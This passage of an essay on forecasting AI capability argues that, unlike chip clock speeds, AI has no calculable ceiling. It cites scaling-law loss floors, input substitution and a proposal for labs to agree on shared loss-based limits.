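AI researchers have no such formula for capability. As Lewis argues, they don't even have a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, so it's unclear what units anyone would use to state a ceiling. Human ability isn't a ceiling, since AI already exceeds it in some areas.

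Loss comes closest to having a calculable limit, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The 2020 scaling law has no floor for loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a law with a floor of 1.69 for their collection of text. At that floor, predicting a token would be about as uncertain, on average, as choosing among five equally likely options. But nobody knows what a model at that floor could do, and reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities after pretraining ends.

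AI developers can also substitute one input for another more freely than chip designers could. A lab that can't get more chips can look for algorithms that need fewer, but chip designers could not make electrons at room temperature less energetic, however much money or ingenuity they applied. Computers helped design better transistors without changing the physics of leakage. AI research may improve the relation between inputs and results, which forecasters would like to treat as fixed.

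Finally, people may decide to stop the trend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Forecasters in 2001 could ignore the possibility that chipmakers would agree to limit clock frequency for safety, but forecasters of AI capability have to estimate whether such agreements will happen.
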